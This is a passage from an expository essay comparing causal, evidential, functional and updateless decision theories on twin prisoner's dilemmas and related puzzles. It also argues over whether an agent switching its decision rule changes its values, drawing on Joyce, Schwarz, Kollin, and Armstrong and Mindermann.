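CDT and FDT can both work from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act under CDT, the agent sets the node for its own physical act, recalculates whatever lies downstream, and leaves the rest alone. FDT performs the same operation on a different node. Its graph contains a node for the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows to everything that depends on that output:

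**functional expected utility of output *a* = E[U | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]**

Here F is the decision function, *x* is its input, and E is the expected value. The "do" means setting a node's value directly and recalculating only what is downstream. The model has to include a node for the output of the procedure that is using the model, but this is harmless because the agent doesn't need to know the node's value to include it.

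For the exact twin, arrows lead from the function's node to both players' acts, and from both acts to the agent's payoff. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It sets the function's output to "cooperate". Both acts change to cooperation, and the payoff is 1.
2. It sets the output to "defect". Both acts change to defection, and the payoff is 0.
3. It compares the two figures and returns "cooperate".

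Under FDT, as under EDT, the dependence *r* is 1 and cooperating has an advantage of +1. In FDT, *r* is 1 because one node controls both acts, whereas in EDT it is 1 because one act is evidence about the other. An FDT agent can therefore compute both payoffs even if it is certain that it will defect, which an EDT agent cannot do.

FDT and EDT can also disagree about exact copies that choose at random. Suppose the function returns a rate of cooperation *t*, and each copy then makes its own draw. The agent's expected payoff is *t*² × 1 + *t*(1 − *t*) × (−1) + (1 − *t*)*t* × 2, which simplifies to *t*. FDT sets the rate, so it picks 1, even if the agent has watched the program cooperate half the time. An EDT agent defects if it knows its rate and evaluates a single draw. It would agree with FDT only if it treated the rate as its choice.

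Supporters of FDT also answer the dominance argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imagining one twin's act changing while the other's stays fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. FDT has its own dominance principle, which holds fixed the link between the twins' outputs instead of the other twin's output. They conclude that each way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories.

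### Choosing a policy before observing anything

Updateless decision theory (UDT) predates FDT and reaches cooperation by a similar route. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) describes an AI's decision algorithm as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps several times. S evaluates each possible output by computing how the world would run if S returned it on input X. The choice also affects any program containing a subroutine that is logically equivalent to S, meaning that the subroutine always gives the same output as S for the same input. An exact twin is logically equivalent to S, so UDT cooperates.

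Dai's program is "updateless" because it keeps its original probabilities after receiving X. Agents that follow CDT or EDT update on what they see. They discard the possible worlds in which they would have seen something else and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's program uses X only to identify which output it is choosing, and it still counts the effects of that output in worlds that X rules out.

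Dai later found a fault in this first version. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coin toss. Someone shows the agent the result and lets it ask for $10 or $20, but also simulates what it would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that picks one output at a time may ask for $10 on heads because it expects it would ask for $10 on tails. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, which are plans for every possible observation. Always asking for $20 earns $20, always asking for $10 earns $10, and the two policies that vary with the coin earn nothing.

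McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired rule as a formula:

**expected utility of policy *f* = sum over histories *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)**

A history is a complete account of how the world might go. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives to history *E* if it implements policy *f*. The agent finds the best policy before it receives any input, then does what that policy prescribes for the input it receives.

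Counterfactual mugging shows what this changes. In Vladimir Nesov's version, published as *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and very reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the deal and asks for the $100. The agent did not know of the deal in advance and will never meet Omega again.

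CDT recommends refusing, because paying costs $100 and causes nothing good. EDT also recommends refusing. The agent has seen tails, so the worlds in which Omega pays out have probability 0, and no act can be evidence that the agent is in one of them. UDT compares the policies from before the toss, taking utility to be proportional to money:

- pay if asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- refuse if asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

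An agent following UDT therefore pays the $100, knowing that it will get nothing in return. The prediction needn't be perfect. If paying rather than refusing raises the probability of Omega's reward on heads by *d*, then paying has an expected advantage of −50 + 5,000*d* dollars, which is positive when *d* is above 0.01.

Updatelessness makes no difference in the plain twin dilemma. The players see nothing before they choose that distinguishes one possible world from another, so they have nothing to update on. With only one possible input, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. UDT cooperates because it treats the output of every equivalent program as part of what it is choosing.

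### A common picture of the theories

Sjölander complains that decision theory still lacks a unified modelling language. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers mechanised causal graphs as a candidate. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event or choice. A mechanised graph adds a second node for the mechanism that determines how that event or choice responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the agent's act is the agent's decision rule, which here means its policy for the problem at hand. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from that rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases its prediction on how the agent is disposed to choose.

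The theories then differ in what they do to the graph:

- EDT conditions on the act. The act is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- CDT sets the act by hand. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act no longer says anything about the prediction.
- FDT sets the rule by hand, and both the act and the prediction change with it.

In the twin dilemma, "setting the rule" is ambiguous because both players run programs compiled from the same source code. It could mean changing the compiled program on the agent's machine, which leaves the twin's program unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues call this the physical notion of causality. It could also mean changing what the source code compiles into everywhere, including on the twin's machine. They call this the logical notion, and FDT uses it.

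Decision theories can be classified by whether they condition, intervene physically or intervene logically, and by whether they update on observations. Of the six resulting theories, all cooperate with the twin except ordinary CDT and an updateless version of CDT. Updateless CDT takes only one box in Newcomb's problem because the agent's rule physically affects the prediction, but it defects in the twin dilemma because the agent's rule doesn't physically affect the twin's rule.

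Two more cases help distinguish the cooperating theories. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million there. The prediction must be conditional on seeing the million, because an agent that took one box only when the million was missing would make any unconditional forecast of its choice wrong.

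Once the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and recommend taking both boxes. FDT and UDT instead choose the policy with the higher expected value. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. Leaving the $1,000 when the million is there then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, compared with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both.

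The other case is XOR blackmail, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. It then gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor asking for $1,000. The predictor, who knows whether there are termites, has sent the letter if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will not pay.

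An agent that follows EDT pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound and refusing is conclusive evidence that it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence doesn't change this, because the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. An agent that follows CDT refuses because paying has no effect on termites. An agent that follows FDT or UDT refuses because paying is the more expensive policy. The policy affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. If *h* is the probability of termites, a policy of paying costs $1,000,000*h* + $1,000(1 − *h*) on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000*h*.

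The table gives the usual verdicts, assuming for EDT that the agent gives both acts nonzero probability and that no tickle defence applies in the first two cases.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Whether the twin's act varies with the agent's when the agent supposes an act |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box | Whether the prediction varies with the act |
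| Transparent boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box | Whether the agent updates on seeing the million |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Whether the agent pays for good news it can't bring about |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Whether a world the agent has ruled out still counts |

An observer who knows an agent's payoffs and sees it cooperate with an exact copy can conclude that it isn't following CDT. But the agent could be following EDT, FDT or UDT. EDT disagrees with the other two about whether to pay the blackmailer in XOR blackmail, whether to leave the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and whether to pay in counterfactual mugging.

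FDT and UDT agree in every row, but they differ in how the agent supposes that its decision function returns a given output. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of FDT, the agent sets the function's node in a causal graph to that output. According to the LessWrong entry, Dai preferred an approach to UDT that is closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on the output as a logical fact it is still unsure about.

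### Supposing that the function returns something else

Both approaches face the main technical objection to these theories. If a deterministic function returns "cooperate", then supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. Both suppositions are impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and they do not agree on what makes one true.

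Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They would have liked to define an operation that revises an agent's beliefs to make a given logical sentence true, but they don't know how. Their formula therefore takes the graph as given, including the arrows out of the function's node. They say working out those arrows from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

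Nobody can yet describe an experiment that would show how the world would be if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. By contrast, one could in principle get the information CDT requires by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording what happens to them. EDT requires only observing what similar agents do and how they fare.

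A poor method of reasoning about hypothetical actions can also lead an agent to get an easy decision wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and already knows it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "If I take the $10, I will get nothing" is true. An agent that relies on such statements can't see that it should have taken the $10.

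### Twins that are only similar

The objection is stronger when the twins run different programs. Sylvester Kollin (2022) observes in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that no real agent can carry out FDT or UDT exactly. It has to estimate probabilities from samples and use rules of thumb where a full calculation would take too long. Two agents with different computing power will take different shortcuts, so they compute different functions even if they aim at the same ideal theory.

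The graph then needs a separate node for each program and a node for the ideal theory, with arrows from the theory to both programs. If the agent sets the output of its own program, this changes neither the ideal theory nor the twin's program, so the dependence *r* is 0 and standard FDT defects, as CDT does. If the agent instead conditions on its program's output, it learns something about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the twin's program will do.

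Suppose, for example, that the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and that each program independently follows the recommendation with probability 0.9. The programs match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so *r* is 0.64, and the advantage of cooperating is 0.28 under conditioning and −1 under the standard version. In general, if each program follows the recommendation with probability *s*, then *r* is (2*s* − 1)², and conditioning favours cooperation when *s* is above about 0.854.

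The example also exposes a weakness in the version that conditions. Kollin adds the proviso that nothing screens off one program's output from the other's, but knowing what the ideal theory recommends does exactly that. An agent with this knowledge is uncertain only about each program's own errors, which are independent, so *r* falls to 0 and the agent defects. EDT defects against a random copy whose rate it knows for the same reason. In a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might well know the ideal recommendation.

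Kollin considers several ways to rescue the standard version. One is that the two programs might happen to be the same, but with the payoffs used here the agent would have to think this more than 50% likely, and even the slightest difference would make them different programs. Another is that both might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple games and take shortcuts only elsewhere. Kollin thinks this would require them to agree exactly on which cases are simple. That seems too strict, since all that matters is whether both compute the same function in this game.

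### Schwarz's criticism and the replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) doubts that the central supposition makes sense even for exact twins. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and published the main complaints after the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz observes that mathematicians also reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then from the supposition that it recommends taking two, it follows that the second box is empty, that it contains a million, and any other claim.

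Schwarz also argues that the agent's revised beliefs would be incoherent. The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while it supposes the falsehood, and basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent would then be certain of some claims without being certain of what they entail, which the laws of probability forbid. Supposing that FDT gives a different answer to one problem might also change its answers to other problems. If it does, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

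Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions. It only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, and people seem to answer such questions fairly well. This shows that useful rules of thumb exist, but it doesn't provide the definition Schwarz requested.

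Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who defects here". Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function, because the predictor or twin responds to the agent's actual function. To keep the two choices matched, the agent would have to imagine everyone else responding as if its actual function had behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

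Another response is to condition instead of intervening. MacDermott and colleagues think an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it gives the same verdicts in the cases they treat as well defined and needs only ordinary correlations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a formal model of this general kind, which ties an agent's beliefs about its own policy to its beliefs about similar agents and doesn't need logical counterfactuals. However, Soares and Fallenstein point out that conditioning still has EDT's problem with acts of probability 0, so it works only as long as the agent hasn't worked out what it will do. Dai, who favoured conditioning, was unsure in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) whether UDT was "even on the right track".

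A reader of Kollin's post defended the standard version, arguing that Kollin takes the nodes too seriously. Agents add nodes for functions to their models to help them predict the results of their decisions. If treating two similar programs as one function predicts their behaviour well, an agent can use one node for both. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise assumes that FDT can use mere similarity between decision functions. This would restore cooperation between near-twins, but FDT has no rule for when two programs are similar enough to share a node. An agent that draws one node gets an *r* near 1 and cooperates, while an agent that draws two gets an *r* of 0 and defects, even if both agents follow FDT, have the same utilities and expect the two programs to match equally often.

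## The argument that a switch leaves values unchanged

A single agent can come to differ from its earlier self in its decision rule alone. Suppose that it follows CDT this year and would defect against an exact copy, and that it follows EDT next year and would cooperate. Suppose also that its utility function and its credences about the world are the same in both years. Call a change of this kind a switch. The argument that a switch changes the agent's behaviour but not its values goes like this:

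1. An agent's values are its utility function over complete outcomes.
2. An agent's decision rule can change while its utility function and its credences about the world stay the same.
3. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two decision rules recommend different acts for the same utility function and the same credences.
4. So an agent's behaviour can change while its values stay the same.

The conclusion follows if the agent does what its rule recommends. The third premise restates the earlier arithmetic, in which cooperating with an exact copy has an advantage of −1 under CDT and +1 under EDT. The copy must match the agent at the time the agent chooses. If the agent switches after being copied, the copy still follows CDT and defects, and the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the copy's.

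CDT and EDT can disagree even when the agent is entirely selfish. *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The system and its copy can each send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. If both send the money, each ends up with a million dollars, and if both take the thousand, each ends up with a thousand. CDT recommends that this agent take the thousand, and EDT recommends that it send the million.

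The argument shows only that an agent can change its decision theory without changing its values. An agent that starts cooperating with its copies may instead have come to care about them, and we would need further evidence to tell which has happened.

### One utility function, two ways of supposing an act

A mathematical result supports the premise that the rule can vary on its own. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility for some probability function and some utility function. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) proved one general enough to serve as a foundation for both CDT and EDT.

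Joyce starts from two rankings. One compares how likely things are under various suppositions, for example whether rain is more likely supposing a west wind than supposing a north wind. The other compares how much the agent wants things under various suppositions. If the rankings obey seven axioms, they determine two functions:

- P(X ‖ C) is the probability of X on the supposition that C. For each C it obeys the laws of probability, and it gives C itself a probability of 1.
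- u(W) is the utility of a fully specified outcome W, whatever the agent is supposing.

The rankings fix P completely, and they fix u apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The value of an act is then:

**value of act A = sum over outcomes W of P(W ‖ A) × u(W)**

The formula does not specify what kind of supposition P represents. Adding a condition that makes P(W ‖ A) the ordinary conditional probability gives EDT, and adding conditions that tie it to the agent's causal beliefs gives CDT. Neither addition changes u. This is the basis for Joyce's remark, quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, that the theories do not compete over value.

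Two agents in the twin dilemma can therefore differ in P even if they share the utilities in the payoff table and all their ordinary credences, including certainty that the two choices will match. They differ because they suppose their own cooperation in different ways.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, likewise writes the two theories with a single value function and gives an everyday example of the two kinds of supposition. Learning that I own a Rolex and not a Timex gives me good evidence that I am rich, but bringing it about that I own a Rolex makes me poorer, because a Rolex costs more. A person can reason either way without any change in how much they want money. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, calls theories of this family "suppositional", including those that replace the usual counterfactual conditional with another that meets a few weak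 constraints.

Joyce's theorem gives the premise less support than it may seem to. One of its axioms, which Joyce calls Invariance of Basic Desires, requires the agent to want a fully specified outcome equally whatever it is supposing. Joyce's reason is that supposing something changes beliefs directly and changes desires only through beliefs. That is plausible here, since an outcome in which both twins cooperate is worth 1 to the agent however the agent came to imagine it. But the theorem assumes this invariance rather than proving it. The theorem proves that one utility function can be used with either theory without contradiction, but not that an agent that changes theories will keep the utility function it had.

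The theorem also covers only theories whose suppositions yield coherent probabilities. FDT would qualify if supposing a different output for the agent's function yielded coherent probabilities, but Schwarz denies that it does. UDT compares policies using the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything, so the theorem could apply to UDT only from that earlier standpoint.

Sjölander builds the separation into a causal model. Two variables, D for the agent's decision theory and M for its subjective model of the world, together determine its act.

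In his model of Newcomb's problem, a separate equation sets utility equal to the certain sum, if the agent takes the box containing it, plus the large sum, if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. D does not appear in this equation. Changing D can change the act and, through the predictor, how much money the agent gets, but each combination of act and prediction keeps the same utility. So a switch may make an agent richer or poorer without changing how much it values money.

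Sjölander mentions that a decision theory could affect utility more directly, since following CDT might make a person so introspective that their well-being suffers. This needn't be a change in values either. If a complete outcome includes the person's state of mind, their utility function already covers being unhappily introspective, and the change of theory has only brought that outcome about.

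Beliefs are harder to keep fixed than values. Sjölander draws an arrow from D to M because a CDT agent may, for example, think more carefully about the effects of its acts than an EDT agent would. Fusco discusses a tighter link, in which learning what prizes are at stake can rationally change an agent's credences about its own choice. Switching decision theories has a similar effect. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects to defect against its twin, and so expects the twin to defect. Once it knows that it follows EDT, it expects both to cooperate. The premise therefore has to exempt the agent's credences about its own choice and anything correlated with that choice. The agent can keep its credences about the rules of the game, whether the twin runs the same program, and whether the two choices will match.

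### Preferences over outcomes, acts and policies

The agent used to prefer defecting and now prefers cooperating, so someone might object that its values have changed. Whether they have depends on what those preferences are about.

Preferences over outcomes rank complete ways things could turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the simplest prisoner's dilemma using only such a ranking. An agent that switches decision theories still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, with the same gaps between them.

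The switch reverses the twin's preferences over acts, which rank the options open to it. But an agent prefers an act because of what it expects from that act. A commuter who takes the train after hearing about roadworks now prefers the train to the car, but still wants only to arrive early. The commuter's preference between acts changed because of a new belief, while the twin's changes because of a new decision rule.

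Switching decision theories doesn't change how desirable the agent finds each act in Jeffrey's sense, which is how much it would welcome the news that it will perform that act. A CDT agent that doesn't yet know what it will do would rather learn that it will cooperate with its exact twin than that it will defect. An EDT agent with the same credences would too, but only the EDT agent chooses on that basis.

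Preferences over policies rank plans that cover every possible observation. They differ from preferences over acts in counterfactual mugging, where paying Omega is the better policy before the toss but a sure loss of $100 once the coin has landed tails. An EDT agent that has seen tails can agree that paying was the better policy, but it still refuses to pay because it chooses by what it expects now. If it switches to UDT, it keeps the same view about which policy was better and starts to act on it.

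### If utilities only summarise choices

All this assumes that an agent's utility function is separate from its choices. Revealed preference theory, which is influential in economics, treats a utility function as only a summary of choices. If that is right, there may be no separate values for a switch to leave unchanged. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) examines a prominent version of this view by the economist Ken Binmore.

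Binmore constructs the payoffs by asking what a player, Adam, would do if he knew that the other player, Eve, had cooperated, and what he would do if he knew that she had defected. In each case, if Adam would defect, Binmore gives defecting the higher payoff. Binmore concludes that a consistent Adam who would defect in both cases will defect whatever he guesses about Eve. On this view, the payoff is higher because Adam would defect, and Binmore calls the reverse explanation, that Adam defects because the payoff is higher, the "causal utility fallacy". The view also implies that anybody who cooperates was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

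Binmore's two questions give an EDT agent the ordering of a prisoner's dilemma, as they do a CDT agent. Suppose the EDT agent learns what its twin has done, while the twin learns nothing. The agent's choice is then no longer evidence about the twin's, so it defects whichever choice it hears of. Yet it cooperates when it doesn't know the twin's choice. This result conflicts with Binmore's claim that an agent that cooperates with its twin has different utilities from one that defects, which would make the third premise false.

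Binmore would have to call the EDT agent inconsistent, because it defects if it knows the twin's choice, whatever that choice is, but cooperates if it doesn't know. The dominance argument says that it should defect in both cases, but EDT permits that argument only when the agent's act is not evidence about the twin's choice. So the dispute is again about the decision rule, and a definition of utility can't settle it.

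Binmore's reasons for defecting also assume a causal view. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls his mother asking what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. His silent answer was "I am not everybody; I am just me", and he asks why it should matter what would happen if his behaviour affected others when it doesn't. This is a good reply to his mother, but an EDT agent doesn't claim to affect its twin. It asks only what its own choice indicates about what its twin will do. In *Rationality* (2015), Binmore argues that a definition of rationality need not include an interpretation of counterfactuals. If so, the definition doesn't settle the question on which CDT and EDT differ.

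Lehtinen objects to Binmore's method on other grounds. A player chooses only a strategy, not one of the four outcomes, so the choices made in a game can't define that game's payoffs. Asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move puts him in a different situation from the one he faces. If such questions are fair, so is asking whether Adam would pick mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and he would.

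Lehtinen still expects players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to defect, because he finds the dominance argument compelling. He also agrees with Binmore that if someone cooperates, the payoff table must have left out some of the player's motives or constraints. That inference holds only if every player reasons causally. Hammond (2008) drops this assumption in a model with many identical players. Some of them think "quasi-magically", in accordance with EDT. They act as if their own behaviour affected whether others conform to a cooperative rule, though they don't believe in any causal link. Hammond shows that this can sustain cooperation even though conforming is strictly dominated for each player. Standard game theory excludes such players, as he notes, but his model includes them without changing the payoffs.

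There are also more general reasons to think that utilities are more than summaries of choices. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, holds that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain choices. He points out that the payoff table itself includes preferences that no choice could reveal, since it represents each player as preferring that the other cooperate, and neither player chooses what the other does. Other preferences are about things that nobody chooses. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man preferring that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

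Choices can even misrepresent the attitudes behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a confused person who ranks bets on a coin as if they thought heads had a probability of 60%, although past tosses have led them to think it is 40%. A theorem that constructs probabilities from preferences gives the wrong figure for this person. The entry therefore recommends treating utilities and probabilities as degrees of desire and belief, which one can sometimes infer from their causes or by introspection.

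If the switched agent's utilities explain its choices, they should explain more than its choice against the twin. The agent should still take $2 over $1 when given the choice, and it should accept the same ordinary gambles as before. An economist can define "utility" as whatever the agent's choice in this one game maximises. Under that definition the utilities do change, but they become useless for predicting what the agent will do anywhere else.

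### Reading values off behaviour

Even if the agent has a utility function apart from its choices, an observer may be unable to discover it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer tries to infer what a human wants and already knows the human's full policy, which is what the human does in every state of an environment. They model the human as a reward function R, which gives each combination of state and action a number from −1 to 1, and a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the human's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, R) fits the observations if *p*(R) is the human's policy.

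For any policy and any reward function, they show, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is. They also construct three pairs that fit any policy at all. Applied to an agent that cooperates with its twin, these become:

- The agent wants nothing and cooperates by fixed habit.
- The agent wants to perform exactly the acts it performs, cooperation included, and always does what it most wants at that moment.
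- The agent wants to avoid exactly those acts and always does what it least wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude these pairs, even though nobody would seriously offer them as accounts of the agent. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the three pairs above contain hardly anything else, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible account, which separates the agent's goals from its biases, is likely to need a longer program. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a fitting pair also gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as complex.

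This part of their case is less secure than the one-line proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The claims about simplicity hold for "reasonable" languages, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

A less contrived ambiguity arises in the twin dilemma. A CDT agent might care about its twin's payoff, counting each unit of it as *w* units of its own. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the twin's by 2, so the advantage of cooperating is −1 + 2*w*. The formula for a selfish agent with dependence *r* is the same, with *r* in place of *w*. A CDT agent with *w* = 0.6 and a selfish EDT agent with *r* = 0.6 therefore both favour cooperation by 0.2. An observer who sees only that an agent used to defect and now cooperates can't tell whether it adopted a new decision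 rule or began to care about its twin.

Watching the agent in more games can help with this last ambiguity if the observer assumes the agent follows one of a few known rules. It doesn't help with the general problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the human does in every state. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward function, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

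The result limits what an outsider can know about a switch, but it doesn't refute the premise that a switch is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves assume that the planner and the reward function are separate and can vary independently. A critic could go further and argue that if behaviour doesn't determine an agent's values, nothing does, so there is no fact about whether they stayed the same. This conclusion is hard to believe of a program that keeps its table of utilities in one file and its choice procedure in another, because a programmer who replaces only the procedure has good reason to say that the table is unchanged. It is more credible for an agent without such a division, whose goals and ways of reasoning an observer can identify only by interpreting its behaviour.

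### Updatelessness as a way of caring

Even someone who knows how a UDT agent reasons cannot clearly separate its rule from its values. When the agent pays Omega $100 after tails, it knows that it will get nothing back. One can say that it wants only money and follows a rule that ignores what it has learned about the coin, or that it has updated like anyone else but cares about what would have happened on heads.

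In the second description, an outcome has to include what Omega would have paid had the coin landed heads. Suppose an agent follows EDT and is certain that the coin landed tails. Its utility is half the money it actually gets plus half the money it would have got had the coin landed the other way. If it pays, it loses $100, and Omega would have given it $10,000 on heads, so the outcome is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950. If it refuses, the outcome is worth 0. It therefore pays, and its figures are exactly those of a UDT agent that wants only money. The redescribed agent has to follow EDT because paying is evidence of what Omega would have predicted but doesn't cause it.

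The redescription works because the formula for UDT multiplies the probability of each history by its utility. The agent's choice depends only on these products, so a number that enters the formula as a probability could just as well represent how much the agent cares about that history. On this reading, an agent that switches from EDT to UDT does change its values, because it begins to care about histories that it knows are not actual.

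One way to judge such a redescription is to change the agent's information and see which numbers change. Suppose the agent learns that the coin had only one chance in a thousand of landing heads. The paying policy is now worth 0.999 × (−100) + 0.001 × 10,000 = −89.90, so a UDT agent that wants only money refuses. To match it, the redescribed agent must also refuse, so its concern for the heads branch has to fall from one half to one thousandth. If its concern stayed at one half, it would go on paying. How much someone wants a thing doesn't usually depend on the bias of a coin, but their credences do. A weight that follows the evidence about chances behaves like a probability, so it is more natural to count it as part of the agent's beliefs or rule.

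A defender of the redescription can answer that the agent cares about each branch in proportion to the chance it had before the toss. This gives the same choices as UDT whatever the coin's bias, so further bets on the coin can't distinguish between the two descriptions. Simplicity doesn't favour the description without this peculiar concern decisively either, if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that it also favours absurd accounts. The values really differ only if something else about the agent corresponds to the concern. For example, the agent might take comfort in the money it would have received, or a distinct part of its internal workings might correspond to this desire. If nothing like this exists, both descriptions fit the agent equally well, and whether a switch to UDT changed its values depends only on which description we choose.

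None of this affects a switch from CDT to EDT in the plain twin dilemma, because neither twin has ruled out a branch that it could still care about. A cruder redescription is that the agent follows CDT and assigns extra utility to the act of cooperating with copies. But if outcomes may include a bonus of any size for the chosen act itself, any behaviour is consistent with CDT. The first premise therefore needs a restriction. A utility function can represent an agent's values only if the distinctions it draws between outcomes matter to the agent, rather than being added by a theorist to match the agent's choices.

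### Decision theory as a normative commitment

The argument also uses "values" in a narrower sense than most people do. People value results, but they also value honesty and fairness as standards for how to act. Someone who thinks that one ought to choose acts by their effects may treat CDT as such a standard. They will criticise others for managing the news, and may be ashamed to catch themselves doing it. If they later come to think that one ought to cooperate with a twin, they have abandoned a standard they used to follow, and in ordinary speech that could well count as a change in values.

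Decision theorists describe their subject in normative terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents CDT as a set of principles of rational choice. It also calls the equality between an act's utility and its expected utility "normative rather than definitional", because a person may mistakenly value a bet at more or less than its expected utility. So someone who follows a decision theory out of conviction accepts a norm about how much to value their options.

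Whether this makes a switch a change in values depends on what accepting a norm involves. One view is that there are facts about which choices are rational, and accepting a norm means believing that it describes them correctly. A reader whom Hofstadter persuades to cooperate has then changed a belief about rationality, as someone might change a belief about arithmetic. Another view is that calling a choice rational expresses approval of it. The reader has then changed something closer to a desire, though one about how to choose rather than what to get. An agent might also have no opinion about norms. A chess program can change its search method without endorsing either method, and a simple agent could switch from CDT to EDT in the same way.

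An agent's utility function might also include the commitment, if the agent cares about how it chooses as well as what it gets. Suppose it dislikes choosing by any rule except CDT and counts each such choice as a loss of 3. If something switches it to EDT, it takes this loss whether it cooperates or defects, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. It cooperates with its twin and ends up with 1 − 3 = −2, whereas it would have had 0 if both twins had stayed with CDT and defected. Its utility function hasn't changed, and the switch has left it worse off by that function.

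The answer to whether a switch changes an agent's values therefore varies with the sense of the word:

| What "values" means | Does the switch change them? |
|---|---|
| How much the agent wants each complete outcome | No |
| How welcome it would be to learn that it will cooperate or defect | No, for a switch from CDT to EDT |
| Which act it prefers against its twin | Yes |
| Utilities defined as a summary of its choice in this one game | Yes, by definition |
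| Concern for branches it knows are not actual | Only for a switch to an updateless theory, and only if the concern is a real want |
| Standards for how one ought to choose | Yes, if the agent held its old rule as a standard and accepting a standard is not just a belief |

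## Telling a changed decision rule from changed values

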